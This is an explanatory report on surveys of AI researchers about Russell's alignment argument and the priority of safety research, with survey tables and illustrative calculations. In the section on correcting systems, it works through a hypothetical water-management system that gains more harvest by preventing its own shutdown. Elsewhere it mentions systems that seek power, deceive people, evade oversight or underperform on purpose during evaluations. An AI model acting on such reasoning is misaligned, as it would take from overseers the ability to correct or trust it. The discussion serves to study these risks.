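# What AI Researchers Say About the Alignment Problem and the Priority of Safety Research

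## The surveys and the questions they ask

The alignment problem is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want, when its stated objective may only partly capture that. Developers build most current AI systems by choosing a measurable objective and training the system to score well on it. That objective is usually a stand-in for what they care about. For example, a company that wants satisfied customers might train a chatbot to earn high ratings, and the version with the highest ratings may be one that flatters people without serving them any better. In a chatbot, this is a nuisance that developers can notice and correct, but alignment researchers worry about the same mismatch in a far more capable system, whose actions people might not be able to check or reverse.

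Alignment is part of the wider field of AI safety research, which is usually contrasted with capabilities research, work aimed mainly at making AI systems do more or perform better. AI Impacts, the organization behind the longest-running survey on the subject, counts work as safety research if its main aim is to reduce the risks of AI systems rather than improve what they can do. Under this definition, a study of how a neural network arrives at its answers is safety research if it is meant to catch dangerous behavior, and capabilities research if it is meant to raise accuracy. Some work serves both aims. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it easier to control and easier to sell. It can also be hard to tell the purpose of a study from the finished paper. People who count safety papers, researchers or budgets often use other definitions, so their numbers are not interchangeable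 with the survey's.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, its lead researcher, has headed every round. Much of the questionnaire is about timing, such as when AI will be able to fold laundry or do a surgeon's job. A smaller part is about the consequences of AI and includes four questions on alignment and safety research. The team has kept nearly all the wording the same from round to round, so readers can compare answers across years.

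AI Impacts surveys people who published at leading venues in the previous year. For the 2016 round, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 authors from the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. Because the field publishes most of its work at conferences, a list of conference authors is fairly close to a list of active researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) describe the next two rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2022 they invited a random half of the authors from the same two conferences, because they were sharing the address list with another survey. In 2023 they invited every author they could reach from six venues, adding the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

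| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | May to June | June to August | October |
| Authors invited | Two venues | Two venues, random half | Six venues |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Answers to the priority question | 167 | 263 | 1,329 |

The change from two venues to six could make comparisons over time unreliable. The team found that the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML (58% of the total) held opinions very similar to those of the full sample. However, the detailed comparison in their appendix covers forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones, so it is only indirect evidence about the alignment and safety questions.

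The numbers in the table's last row are much smaller than the numbers of respondents because each person sees only part of the questionnaire. To cover many topics in a survey that takes about 15 minutes, the team randomly assigns each respondent some of the questions. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, which Grace published in October 2025, most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents. An average of 96% of those who saw a question in 2023 answered it, so the small numbers don't mean that people skipped the awkward questions, as some readers have thought.

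Because respondents are assigned questions at random, the smaller group that answers a question should resemble the larger one, but its results are less precise. For a share *p* among *n* answers, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is largest when *p* is one half. At that point it is about 8 percentage points for the 167 people who answered the priority question in 2016, 6 points for the 263 in 2022 and just under 3 for the 1,329 in 2023. A gap of five points between 2016 and 2022 could easily be noise. The formula also covers only random sampling error, so it doesn't account for any bias that arises if the people who declined the survey think differently from those who took it.

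### The four questions

Three of the four questions, the Russell questions, follow an excerpt from a 2014 essay by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell argued that a highly capable system with an incomplete objective may produce results that nobody wanted. Respondents judge whether the excerpt points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on that problem today, and how hard the problem is. The fourth, the priority question, defines AI safety research with a few examples and asks how much society should prioritize it. This question does not depend on Russell's argument. The table below condenses the wording in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

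| Question | Point of comparison | Five possible answers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | None | Not a real problem; not an important one; moderately important; very important; among the most important in the field |
| Present value | Other problems in AI | Much less, less, equally, more or much more valuable |
| Difficulty | Other problems in AI | Much easier, easier, equally hard, harder or much harder |
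| Priority | The priority society gives it now | Much less, less, about the same, more or much more |

The midpoints of these similar-looking scales mean different things. On the importance question, two of the answers are versions of "no" and three are versions of "yes", so a respondent with a lukewarm opinion who picks the middle option has already agreed that the problem is important. A summary that counts the top three answers will give a much stronger impression than one that counts the top two, so readers need to know which answers were counted. The reported wording of the fourth answer also differs. Grace and colleagues printed it in their account of the 2016 survey as "an important problem", but the 2023 version has "very important", and the 2025 article plots all three rounds under the later label. Neither article explains the difference, which could matter because "very" sets a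 higher bar.

The middle answer on present value and difficulty is that Russell's problem is equal to other problems in AI. This is a demanding comparison for value, because researchers presumably chose their own topics as more worthwhile than the alternatives, and they can consider Russell's problem serious while rating it no more valuable than others. The word "today" also matters, since someone may expect the problem to become urgent but think that useful work on it must wait for more advanced systems. A researcher can therefore rate the problem low on present value and still consider it highly important.

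The midpoint of the priority question is whatever the respondent believes society's current level of effort to be. If society's effort grows between two surveys, an unchanged percentage of people asking for "more" would imply support for a higher level of effort than before. Respondents say what society should do, but they do not have to say what it should give up in exchange or whether they would do any of the research themselves.

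Respondents read a prominent colleague's case for taking the problem seriously, and no rebuttal, immediately before judging whether it is important, which may push agreement upwards. AI Impacts reports no version of the Russell questions without the excerpt, so the effect cannot be measured directly. Different people also appear to have answered the two sets of questions. In 2023, 1,322 respondents answered the importance question and 1,329 answered the priority question, together almost exactly the 2,650 who finished the survey. If each person received only one set, the data cannot show whether the people who consider Russell's problem important are the same people who want more safety research.

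### What a percentage can support

If 60% of respondents choose a particular answer, that figure describes only the people who published at certain venues in a certain year and replied. Applying it to everyone AI Impacts invited assumes that those who replied resemble those who did not. Applying it to AI researchers in general also requires a judgment about how well the venues represent the field. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that even the six venues of 2023 leave out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI and ethics. Researchers there study harms such as discrimination and may well have different views about which safety problems deserve attention.

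The percentage also does not represent the people who run AI laboratories. In 2016, 82% of respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry (a few did both). In 2023 the team compared samples of people who had and had not replied, and found that industry researchers were only 61% as common among those who replied as among those who did not. Company staff who do not publish at these venues never receive an invitation. Other sources record the opinions of laboratory insiders. For example, in *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. But such a statement attracts people who agree with it, and without a count of those who read it and declined to sign, it cannot provide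 a percentage.

The answers are also unreliable as forecasts. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because wording alone can double them. In 2023 the team asked in two ways when AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some people gave the year by which they thought the chance would reach a certain level, and others gave the chance that it would happen by a certain year. The two phrasings are logically equivalent, but the 50% point was 17 years away under the first and 34 years away under the second.

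The Russell questions and the priority question ask for judgments rather than predictions, so they avoid the worst of this problem. Researchers are better placed to make some of these judgments than others. Someone who works in AI has a good basis for comparing the difficulty of two problems in the field. How much society should spend on one of them depends partly on values and competing needs, on which an AI researcher has no special authority. The answers are still evidence of what researchers think. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, argues that the centre's survey of more than 4,000 researchers is valuable because it shows how people close to the technology perceive its risks. Such evidence is enough to test some common claims. Grace notes that people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries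 about human extinction, and a survey can refute that claim even if every individual forecast in it is poor.

### Who replies, and who pays

In the 2023 survey, 2,778 of the 18,459 people with working email addresses answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. Large surveys often have response rates no higher than this. Grace cites a 2003 analysis that implies a rate of around 10% when the invitation list exceeds 20,000, and O'Donovan and colleagues got 4% in a comparable survey of AI researchers in 2025. But a sample can be skewed even when the response rate is normal. If 60% of the 15% who replied hold some opinion, the share among everyone invited could in theory be anything from 9% (if no one else holds it) to 94% (if everyone else does). Narrowing that range requires some evidence that people's opinions did not much affect whether they replied.

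AI Impacts tried to keep researchers' opinions about AI risk from affecting whether they took its 2023 survey. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team offered $50, after a pilot showed that payment raised participation, and sent several reminders. Invitees could still have guessed the subject, since the emails included some of the organizers' names and affiliations and links to earlier rounds, and 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey left without answering anything. Mitchell, who ignored her own invitation, suspected that busy senior researchers do the same and that junior ones fill the gap. The team's figures partly support this: authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as invited authors in general. It is reassuring that seniority made little difference to how respondents rated the chance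 of extremely bad outcomes from AI, but this does not directly show whether it affected answers to the alignment and priority questions.

Other critics have focused on the survey's sponsors. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy supported the 2016 round, and Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the next two. Open Philanthropy backs effective altruism, a movement that aims to use resources to do the most good and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to human survival. Several researchers told Scientific American that this outlook had shaped the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questionnaire and declined to take part because he thought many questions presupposed an existential threat. Tim van Erven, a machine learning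 researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it. He felt that emphasizing extinction without specifying how it would happen drew attention away from more urgent harms.

Grace replied in October 2025 that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of it goes to respondents to reduce bias. She argued that it would be strange to spend around $100,000 on that and then deliberately bias the results. She accepted that AI safety specialists are probably more likely to respond, but believes that they are few. Only 10.3% of respondents reported having thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and she treats this as a rough upper limit on the specialists' share. If all of those people had chosen the same answer, removing them would lower a reported 60% for that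 answer to about 55%. Less is known about people who decline because they dislike the survey. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people why they had declined. Twelve explained, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

Grace's reply is a fairly convincing defense against the charge that the team slanted its results, and the anonymized data are public. It is a weaker answer to Dietterich, who objects to the choice of questions, because a funder can influence what a survey covers without influencing the responses. Dietterich also disliked having to assume that machines will someday outperform people at every task, but neither the Russell questions on alignment nor the priority question requires that assumption.

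## Whether the problem is real and important

The Russell questions are based on an argument Russell made in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a short reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier in the online magazine Edge. Russell was concerned with machines that make very good decisions, not with machines that become conscious and turn on people. A good decision here is one that scores highly on a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. The argument has three premises: the utility function leaves out some of what people value, a powerful optimizer often pushes the omitted things to extremes, and a highly capable system may be hard to correct once it is running.

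### What the objective leaves out

Human values are hard to define precisely, so a machine's utility function may not match them. People tend to notice what the designers left out only when it is missing from the result. Folklore has many examples of this mistake. *AIs as Modern Genies*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, cites Tithonus, who received immortality but not youth.

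In a 2015 essay for Edge, Russell wrote that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions." This distinction answers the objection that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also understand what its designers meant. A system's knowledge of the world is separate from its objective, so improving the knowledge does not fix the objective. A system could correctly predict that people will hate an outcome and choose it anyway, because its objective does not take their dislike into account.

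The objection is harder to dismiss if designers can use the machine's understanding to have it learn what people value and pursue that. Russell recommended research on this. He described one method, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behavior. A household robot that watches its owner make coffee would learn that coffee is worth providing in the morning, without coming to want coffee itself. He saw reasons for optimism in the vast record of what people do and how they feel about it, and in the commercial pressure to get such robots right. Designers might also make a machine cautious enough to consult people before doing anything serious. But he warned that people are inconsistent and weak-willed, and that nobody yet knew how much a small error in a machine's learned values would grow as the machine became more capable.

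Language models have since strengthened the objection, because a system trained on huge amounts of human writing can usually work out what a request means. Even so, training may not produce the objective that developers had in mind. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) note in *Position*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, that a system's goals may differ from those its developers intended or specified. The first premise still holds, although someone who expects value learning to go well has a decent reason to consider the problem real but modest.

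### What happens to the things left out

For the second premise, Russell argued that if a system optimizes a function of *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values.

Suppose a village has 100 units of water each season to divide among crops, a stream and homes, and installs a system whose only objective is a large harvest. Each unit of water on the crops produces one tonne of food. The objective depends on only one of the three variables, but the villagers care about all three. For illustration, let the villagers value an allocation at the cube root of *crops × stream × homes*, which is zero if any use gets nothing and peaks at 33.3 when each gets a third.

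| Crops | Stream | Homes | Harvest (the objective) | Value to the villagers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 31.7 |
| 40 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 33.0 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 28.8 |
| 80 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 20.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Going from the first row to the second doubles the harvest and leaves the villagers slightly better off. Anyone who checked the system at that point would conclude that its objective was good. But every further gain in the harvest makes the village worse off, and at the system's optimum nobody has anything to drink. The same objective that does some good when a weak optimizer can redirect only 20 units ruins the village when the optimizer is strong.

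Adding the missing items one at a time does not solve this. If the villagers notice the dry stream and require at least 20 units for it, the harvest is largest when the crops get 80 units, the stream gets 20 and the homes still get none, so the value to the villagers is zero again.

Critics can fairly object that this result depends on the harvest growing with every extra unit of water and on all three uses drawing on the same supply. If the crops could absorb only 50 units, the system would gain nothing by taking more, and an even split of the rest would give the villagers 31.5, which is close to the best they can do. But the harvest would be the same if the stream got 50 units and the homes got none, so the system would have no reason to choose the even split. Competition for a shared supply is also common, because most things people value take up money, energy, land or time that could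 serve some other objective. Russell wrote "often", and with that qualifier the premise seems right.

Jha and colleagues mention a milder case from existing technology. A recommender system, which picks the posts or videos a person sees next, may do just what its designers want by maximizing clicks, but critics argue that it damages social cohesion or truthfulness.

### Correcting the system afterwards

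In practice, the villagers would notice the dry taps and turn the system off. They would suffer lasting harm only if they couldn't do so. The technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2022) quotes a later version of the argument, in which Russell remarks that people who get three wishes from a genie always use the third to undo the first two. The third premise is that people may not be able to undo what they asked a capable enough machine to do.

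According to the excerpt that AI Impacts shows respondents, any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and to acquire resources, because both help it complete its task. Suppose the villagers intend to switch the system off after one season and return to a harvest of 40 tonnes. Over ten seasons, allowing the shutdown yields 100 + 9 × 40 = 460 tonnes, and preventing it yields 1,000. If the system can work this out and has some means of preventing the shutdown, the plan to do so scores higher, whether or not the system fears death.

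Lanier thought that worrying about the algorithm was a distraction. In *The Myth Of AI*, the Edge essay Russell was answering, Lanier asked readers to imagine cheap 3D-printed drones that kill people. He argued that it makes little difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI program send them out. The danger, in his view, lies in the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world, so society should find ways to control such devices. Such controls are surely sensible whoever the operator is. But developers build capable AI to do things, and a water system that cannot move any valves is safe but useless. If Russell is right about resources, a system would also have a reason to gain control of more actuators than its designers gave it.

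A more serious objection is that the premise assumes a system that plans many seasons ahead and ranks its plans by a fixed score. The comparison between 460 and 1,000 tonnes would affect only such a system's choices. A system might be highly capable at short tasks and never make such a comparison. One reply is that customers will want AI that can carry out long projects with little supervision, which gives developers a strong incentive to build systems that plan ahead. This prediction about what people will build is plausible, but it isn't enough to support Russell's claim about "any" sufficiently capable system.

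Researchers seem to find this premise the most doubtful. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked about 650 respondents how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. Taking actions to attain power was rated least likely, and it was the only trait whose median answer fell below an even chance. Opinions varied widely, but the low rating is a sign of fairly strong doubt, because a few such systems would have been enough to count. By contrast, 82% thought it likely or very likely that AI would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, a trait much closer to Russell's second premise.

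### How researchers answered in 2023

AI Impacts asked whether Russell's argument "points at an important problem", and 1,322 respondents answered.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| No, not a real problem | 5% |
| No, not an important problem | 9% |
| Yes, a moderately important problem | 32% |
| Yes, a very important problem | 41% |
| Yes, among the most important problems in the field | 13% |

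In total, 86% of respondents chose one of the three versions of "yes", compared with about two thirds in an earlier AI Impacts summary of the 2016 round. That 86% includes 32% who consider the problem moderately important and 54% who rated it more important than that. The 54% is a small majority, with a margin of error just under 3 points.

Only 5% of respondents said that the problem is not real. To hold that view consistently, someone has to reject at least one of Russell's premises. The 9% who said that the problem is not important could accept all of them. They may expect developers to fix poor objectives routinely, as they fix other bugs, or think that machines able to resist correction are too far off to matter.

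These two groups would need different evidence to change their minds. An experiment in which a system ruins something its objective omits should trouble a person who denies the problem, but it would have little effect on a person who already expects such failures and thinks developers can manage them. AI Impacts did not ask for reasons, so nobody knows which premise the deniers reject.

At the other end of the scale, only 13% placed the problem among the most important in the field. This is surprisingly low if most of the others accept the whole argument, because a machine that pursues the wrong goal and resists correction could do more damage than almost any other failure in AI. Perhaps they think the third premise is unlikely. They may also, like some scientists, reserve "important" for problems that someone has a promising way to attack. A grave problem with no obvious solution would then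 rank lower.

### Three meanings of "alignment"

People who give the same answer may also have different problems in mind. The machine learning literature uses "alignment" for several things. Jha and colleagues sort these by what researchers are trying to align, and with what, and identify three main ideals. The last column of the table below applies each ideal to the village.

| Ideal | What researchers want to align | With what | A failure in the village |
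|---|---|---|---|
| Task Reliability | AI behavior that they can measure | The developers' intentions | The system misreads a sensor and floods a field |
| Social Judiciousness | AI systems in the settings where people use them | An outside moral or social standard | The poorest households lose their water first |
| Takeover Avoidance | The goals of very advanced future systems | Goals that do not lead to a takeover | The system blocks attempts to turn it off |

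The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 among researchers concerned about AI takeover, and others later adopted it. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, used the word to mean reliability. It described language models as not aligned with their users because their output could be untruthful, toxic or unhelpful. Researchers who study social harms, such as biased facial recognition and the spread of misinformation, do not always use the word "alignment".

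Jha and colleagues argue that these ideals can conflict. For example, reducing a language model's tendency to make things up makes it more reliable and may limit misinformation. Researchers who fear a takeover might still object, because the same work makes the model more competent, and they consider a competent system with the wrong goals dangerous. They also worry about models knowing more about their own situation, because that knowledge could help a misaligned model evade oversight or deliberately underperform during an evaluation. They might accept the work on made-up answers if it came with specific countermeasures. Still, two researchers who both support "alignment" could disagree about whether a particular project helps.

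AI Impacts' web page on the 2023 survey reports the results of the Russell questions under the heading "The alignment problem", while its later article, by Grace and colleagues, refers to Russell's description of a key concern with highly advanced AI. The article's label is clumsier but more accurate, because respondents judged one particular argument rather than alignment in general.

### What a "yes" commits a respondent to

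A respondent can agree that an argument "points at" an important problem without thinking the argument is sound. Someone who rejects the third premise can still answer "yes" by reading the first two as a warning about badly specified objectives in systems people already use. A researcher who wants to fix clickbait and one who fears losing control of superhuman machines could both choose "very important".

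The excerpt also makes fairly modest claims. AI Impacts introduces it as an argument for why highly advanced AI "might" pose a risk, and Russell says only that the result "may be" highly undesirable. Respondents did not judge the stronger statement in the later version that Wladawsky-Berger quotes, where Russell says that a catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who cannot fully specify what they want.

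Many of those who answered "yes" evidently do not expect a catastrophe. Grace and colleagues asked every respondent to assume that machines will someday outperform people at every task, and to estimate the chance that the long-run result will be extremely bad, such as human extinction. The median answer was 5%, and 62% of respondents put the chance below 10%. Since 86% considered the problem at least moderately important, and 86% and 62% add up to 148%, at least about 48% of respondents must hold both views. This calculation relies on the random assignment of questions.

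That minimum depends somewhat on wording. The team asked 661 respondents for the chance that human inability to control advanced AI will cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. This question is closer to Russell's concern, and the median answer was higher, at 10%. Because 49% of respondents answered below 10%, the overlap between this group and those who consider the problem important is at least 35 percentage points.

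People can be concerned about an outcome they think is unlikely. Even a 5% chance of human extinction would be an excellent reason to call a problem important, and 58% of respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was at least that likely. But the other 42% gave a lower figure, and by the same arithmetic at least 28% of respondents both gave a figure below 5% and answered "yes" to Russell's question.

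The team also asked 671 respondents to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research. Eleven percent said "almost entirely" and 44% said "to a large extent". At least 41% of respondents must therefore have given one of these answers and also considered Russell's problem at least moderately important. A researcher can consistently think that the public worries about the wrong things and take incomplete objectives seriously. Russell himself dismissed "spooky emergent consciousness" at the start of the excerpt.

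## Whether the problem is hard and worth working on now

Most respondents to the 2023 survey considered Russell's problem important. AI Impacts also asked them how hard the problem is, and how valuable it is to work on today, compared with other problems in AI.

| Compared with other problems in AI | Difficulty | Value of working on it today |
|---|---|---|
| Much higher | 21% | 9% |
| Higher | 36% | 22% |
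| Equal | 30% | 39% |
| Lower | 10% | 22% |
| Much lower | 3% | 8% |
| Number of answers | 1,274 | 1,321 |

About 57% of respondents rated the alignment problem harder than other problems and only 13% rated it easier, with a margin of error just under 3 points. They split almost evenly on the value of working on it now, with 31% rating it above other problems and 30% below. Grace and colleagues correctly conclude that participants did not generally think it more valuable to work on this problem today than on others, but 70% thought it at least as valuable.

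Of the respondents, 86% considered the problem at least moderately important, and 69% rated working on it now as no more valuable than other work. At least 55% must therefore have done both. If "important" covers only the top two answers on the importance scale, which 54% chose, the minimum is 23%.

### What "hard" could mean

AI Impacts did not define "hard". Forty-eight fewer people answered the difficulty question than the importance question, perhaps because they weren't sure what to compare.

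Some may have meant that the problem is conceptually unclear, so nobody can say exactly what a solution would look like. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts alignment with the pursuit of general intelligence. Researchers can agree on a working definition of general intelligence and make progress towards it without a full theory of intelligence. Alignment also concerns what a system must not do, and it requires people to understand AI well enough to anticipate a bad objective. In the village with the water system, anyone can weigh the harvest, but nobody can list everything the system should never do to increase it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgments of 272 experts over several rounds, one participant wrote that "we have no unified theory" for understanding or mitigating how goals emerge in AI systems.

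A problem can also be clear but technically hard. Tracing how a neural network reached a decision, for example, means following the combined effect of billions of numbers. Researchers know roughly what they want from an explanation of the decision, and more staff and better tools should help them make progress.

Alignment is also difficult to test. A developer can measure a chatbot's accuracy in an afternoon, but can't safely test whether a powerful system would resist being turned off, because the test would require giving it the means to resist. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites a short post arguing that such "unsafe to verify" tasks may make alignment harder to automate than capabilities research. Researchers have to experiment on weaker systems or in artificial settings instead, and then judge how far the results carry over.

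Finally, the problem may have no solution. People's values conflict, so perhaps no objective could satisfy everyone. It may also be impossible to guarantee the behavior of a system much more capable than its overseers. The survey's scale has no separate answer for this view, so a respondent who held it would probably have chosen "much harder", as would people who expect a solution after a lot of work.

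The four meanings call for different responses. A technically demanding problem needs more engineers, but they may not help much with a conceptually unclear one until someone finds a better way to frame it. If testing is slow, researchers should start early. If there is no solution, it might be sensible to avoid building certain systems. The 57% therefore doesn't show support for any particular research program, or for research in general.

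Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the survey, disagrees with the majority. In a March 2023 post that Jha and colleagues cite, he called the magnitude of the problem "ridiculously overblown" and wrote that people widely underestimate our ability to solve it. The alignment researcher Jan Leike has since taken a milder position in an essay titled "Alignment is not solved, but is increasingly looking solvable". A problem can look solvable and still be harder than most others in the field, so Leike's view is compatible with the majority's answer, while LeCun's probably isn't.

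### What researchers expected of future systems

Two other parts of the 2023 survey give indirect evidence about how hard the problem is. In one, AI Impacts asked 912 respondents whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, meaning that the AI correctly explains its internal decision-making in a way people can understand.

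| Chance that users can know the true reasons in 2028 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Very unlikely (under 10%) | 26% |
| Unlikely (10–40%) | 35% |
| Even odds (40–60%) | 20% |
| Likely (60–90%) | 15% |
| Very likely (over 90%) | 5% |

(These figures come from the 2025 article by Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts' web page gives 5% for "very unlikely", which must be a misprint, because the column would then add up to only 80%.)

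So 61% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. This matters for alignment because good behavior alone doesn't reveal a system's objective. Suppose the village's water system reports that it cut the flow to the stream to repair a pipe. If that is the true reason, the villagers can decide whether they agree with it. If the system has only produced an explanation that people tend to accept, they learn nothing about what it will do next season.

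The evidence is indirect because a well-aligned system may be unable to explain itself. Respondents were also thinking about ordinary users, whereas a specialist with access to a model's internals might learn more. But their pessimism about explanations suggests that they expected one of the main ways of checking a system's objective to remain unavailable for some years.

The other evidence comes from the question about traits of AI systems in 2043. The median answer was at least an even chance for every trait except power-seeking. These traits included sometimes deceiving humans to achieve a goal without any human having intended this. 69% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some systems would frequently behave in ways that surprise people. The median answer was an even chance that some systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. That is more hopeful than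 the answer for 2028, but the 2043 standard is also easier to meet, since a few trustworthy systems would be enough.

These answers suggest that most respondents did not expect researchers to have solved alignment within 20 years. They don't show whether respondents thought some unwanted traits would persist because nobody would know how to remove them, or because developers would find them tolerable and put their effort elsewhere. Opinions also varied, and no more than 55% of respondents chose "very likely" or "very unlikely" for any trait.

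### Why an important problem may not deserve more work today

A problem can be important because much is at stake, but the value of working on it now depends on how much difference extra work would make. Effective altruists often estimate this value by combining three factors: scale (how much good a full solution would do), tractability (how much of the problem additional effort would solve) and neglectedness (how few people are already working on it).

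Let *S* be the benefit of solving the whole problem, *T* the share of it that doubling the present effort would solve, and *N* the number of people already at work. One more person increases the effort by 1/*N* and so solves roughly *T*/*N* of the problem. The value of that person's work is then

*V* = *S* × *T* / *N*.

The table below uses invented numbers to compare alignment with a more ordinary problem, software that misreads medical scans.

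| Problem | Scale (*S*) | Tractability (*T*) | People (*N*) | Value of one more person (*V*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread scans | 100 | 10% | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Alignment, with a promising approach | 1,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.1 |
| Alignment, without one | 1,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 0.01 |
| Alignment, without one, in a larger field | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.001 |

Alignment is ten times as important as misread scans in all three of its rows, but an extra person working on it does ten times as much good as one working on scans in one row, the same amount in another, and a tenth as much in the third. Three researchers who agreed completely about the stakes could therefore answer "much more valuable", "as valuable" and "much less valuable".

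Survey respondents may have thought the problem was more important than most but also harder, so that the two judgments roughly cancelled out and they rated it level with other work. This is only a guess about their reasoning, and it leaves out how neglected the problem is. A respondent who overestimated the number of people working on alignment would have rated additional work too low.

The formula has weaknesses. People can count researchers fairly well, but tractability is mostly guesswork, and a tenfold error is enough to reverse the ranking. The formula also treats each person's contribution as separate, though in research a few early people may find the approach that everyone else then uses. If the hundred people in the third row discovered something that moved alignment to the second row, everyone who joined later would be ten times as productive, but the formula doesn't count that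 gain as part of the hundred people's contribution.

### Waiting for better information

The formula also leaves out timing. Someone may rate alignment low on present value because they expect dangerous systems to be far away and later researchers to have better tools and know what the systems look like. Work on a future technology can easily end up fitting a design that nobody builds. Russell's example of value learning was a household robot, but the first capable systems were language models. Some of the early thinking still carried over, since developers now train these models partly on people's judgments of their answers, which is another way to infer what people want without writing it down.

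The risk of waiting depends on how long the work takes. Suppose that solving alignment needs 15 years of research, and hiring more people cannot shorten this because each step depends on the one before. A program that started in late 2023 would finish in 2038. The survey's combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so the chance that such machines would arrive before the program finished is between 10% and 50%. If the program started ten years later, it would finish in 2048 and the chance would be slightly over 50%.

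A researcher who expects slower progress would see less reason to hurry. When AI Impacts asked a different group of respondents when all occupations, rather than all tasks, would be automated, their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. On those figures, a program that started in 2023 would have only about a 10% chance of finishing too late. AI Impacts has never explained the gap of almost 70 years between the two forecasts, so whether a person thinks there is time may depend on which version of the question they have in mind.

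### Hamming's test

The mathematician Richard Hamming would have objected to calling alignment important in the case described in the third row of the table. In *You and Your Research*, a talk to scientists, Hamming (1986) recalled that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity while he was there. Success at any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. But "it's not the consequence that makes a problem important," he said, and he did not consider these problems important because nobody had a reasonable way to attack them.

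Hamming used "important" to mean something close to what AI Impacts calls present value, so a respondent who uses the word his way would be answering nearly the same question twice. A reader of thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, offered a similar explanation for the survey's result on present value, suggesting that researchers may believe alignment is intractable, either for now or inherently.

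If alignment is intractable only for now, Hamming's own advice is to keep looking for a way to attack it. He said that most great scientists keep between 10 and 20 important problems in mind, looking for a way to attack them, and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one. That would justify a modest but steady effort, which would be wasted if alignment is intrinsically intractable.

Hamming's test may not fully apply here. He was advising individuals who wanted to do outstanding science, and society has other things to consider when it decides which dangers to study. The comparison with antigravity is also imperfect, because neglecting antigravity harms nobody, whereas companies are building more capable AI whether or not anyone knows how to align it.

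Alignment researchers also have several approaches to try. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites proposals to train a model of people's preferences and use it to guide another system, to have AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge, and to surround a model with safeguards that work even if it tries to subvert them. Each is specific enough to build and test, so alignment is no longer in the same position as teleportation. Whether any of them would work on a system far more capable than its overseers is still in dispute.

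### The "too early" argument in 2016

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, made the best-known case that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was too distant to worry about. He was arguing against *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Etzioni sent fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence a single question about when superintelligence would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows responded, or 41% of those he asked.

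| Expected arrival of superintelligence | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Less than a decade away | 0% |
| Between 10 and 25 years away | 7.5% |
| Over 25 years away | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Since 92.5% of the fellows chose one of the last two answers, he concluded that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity.

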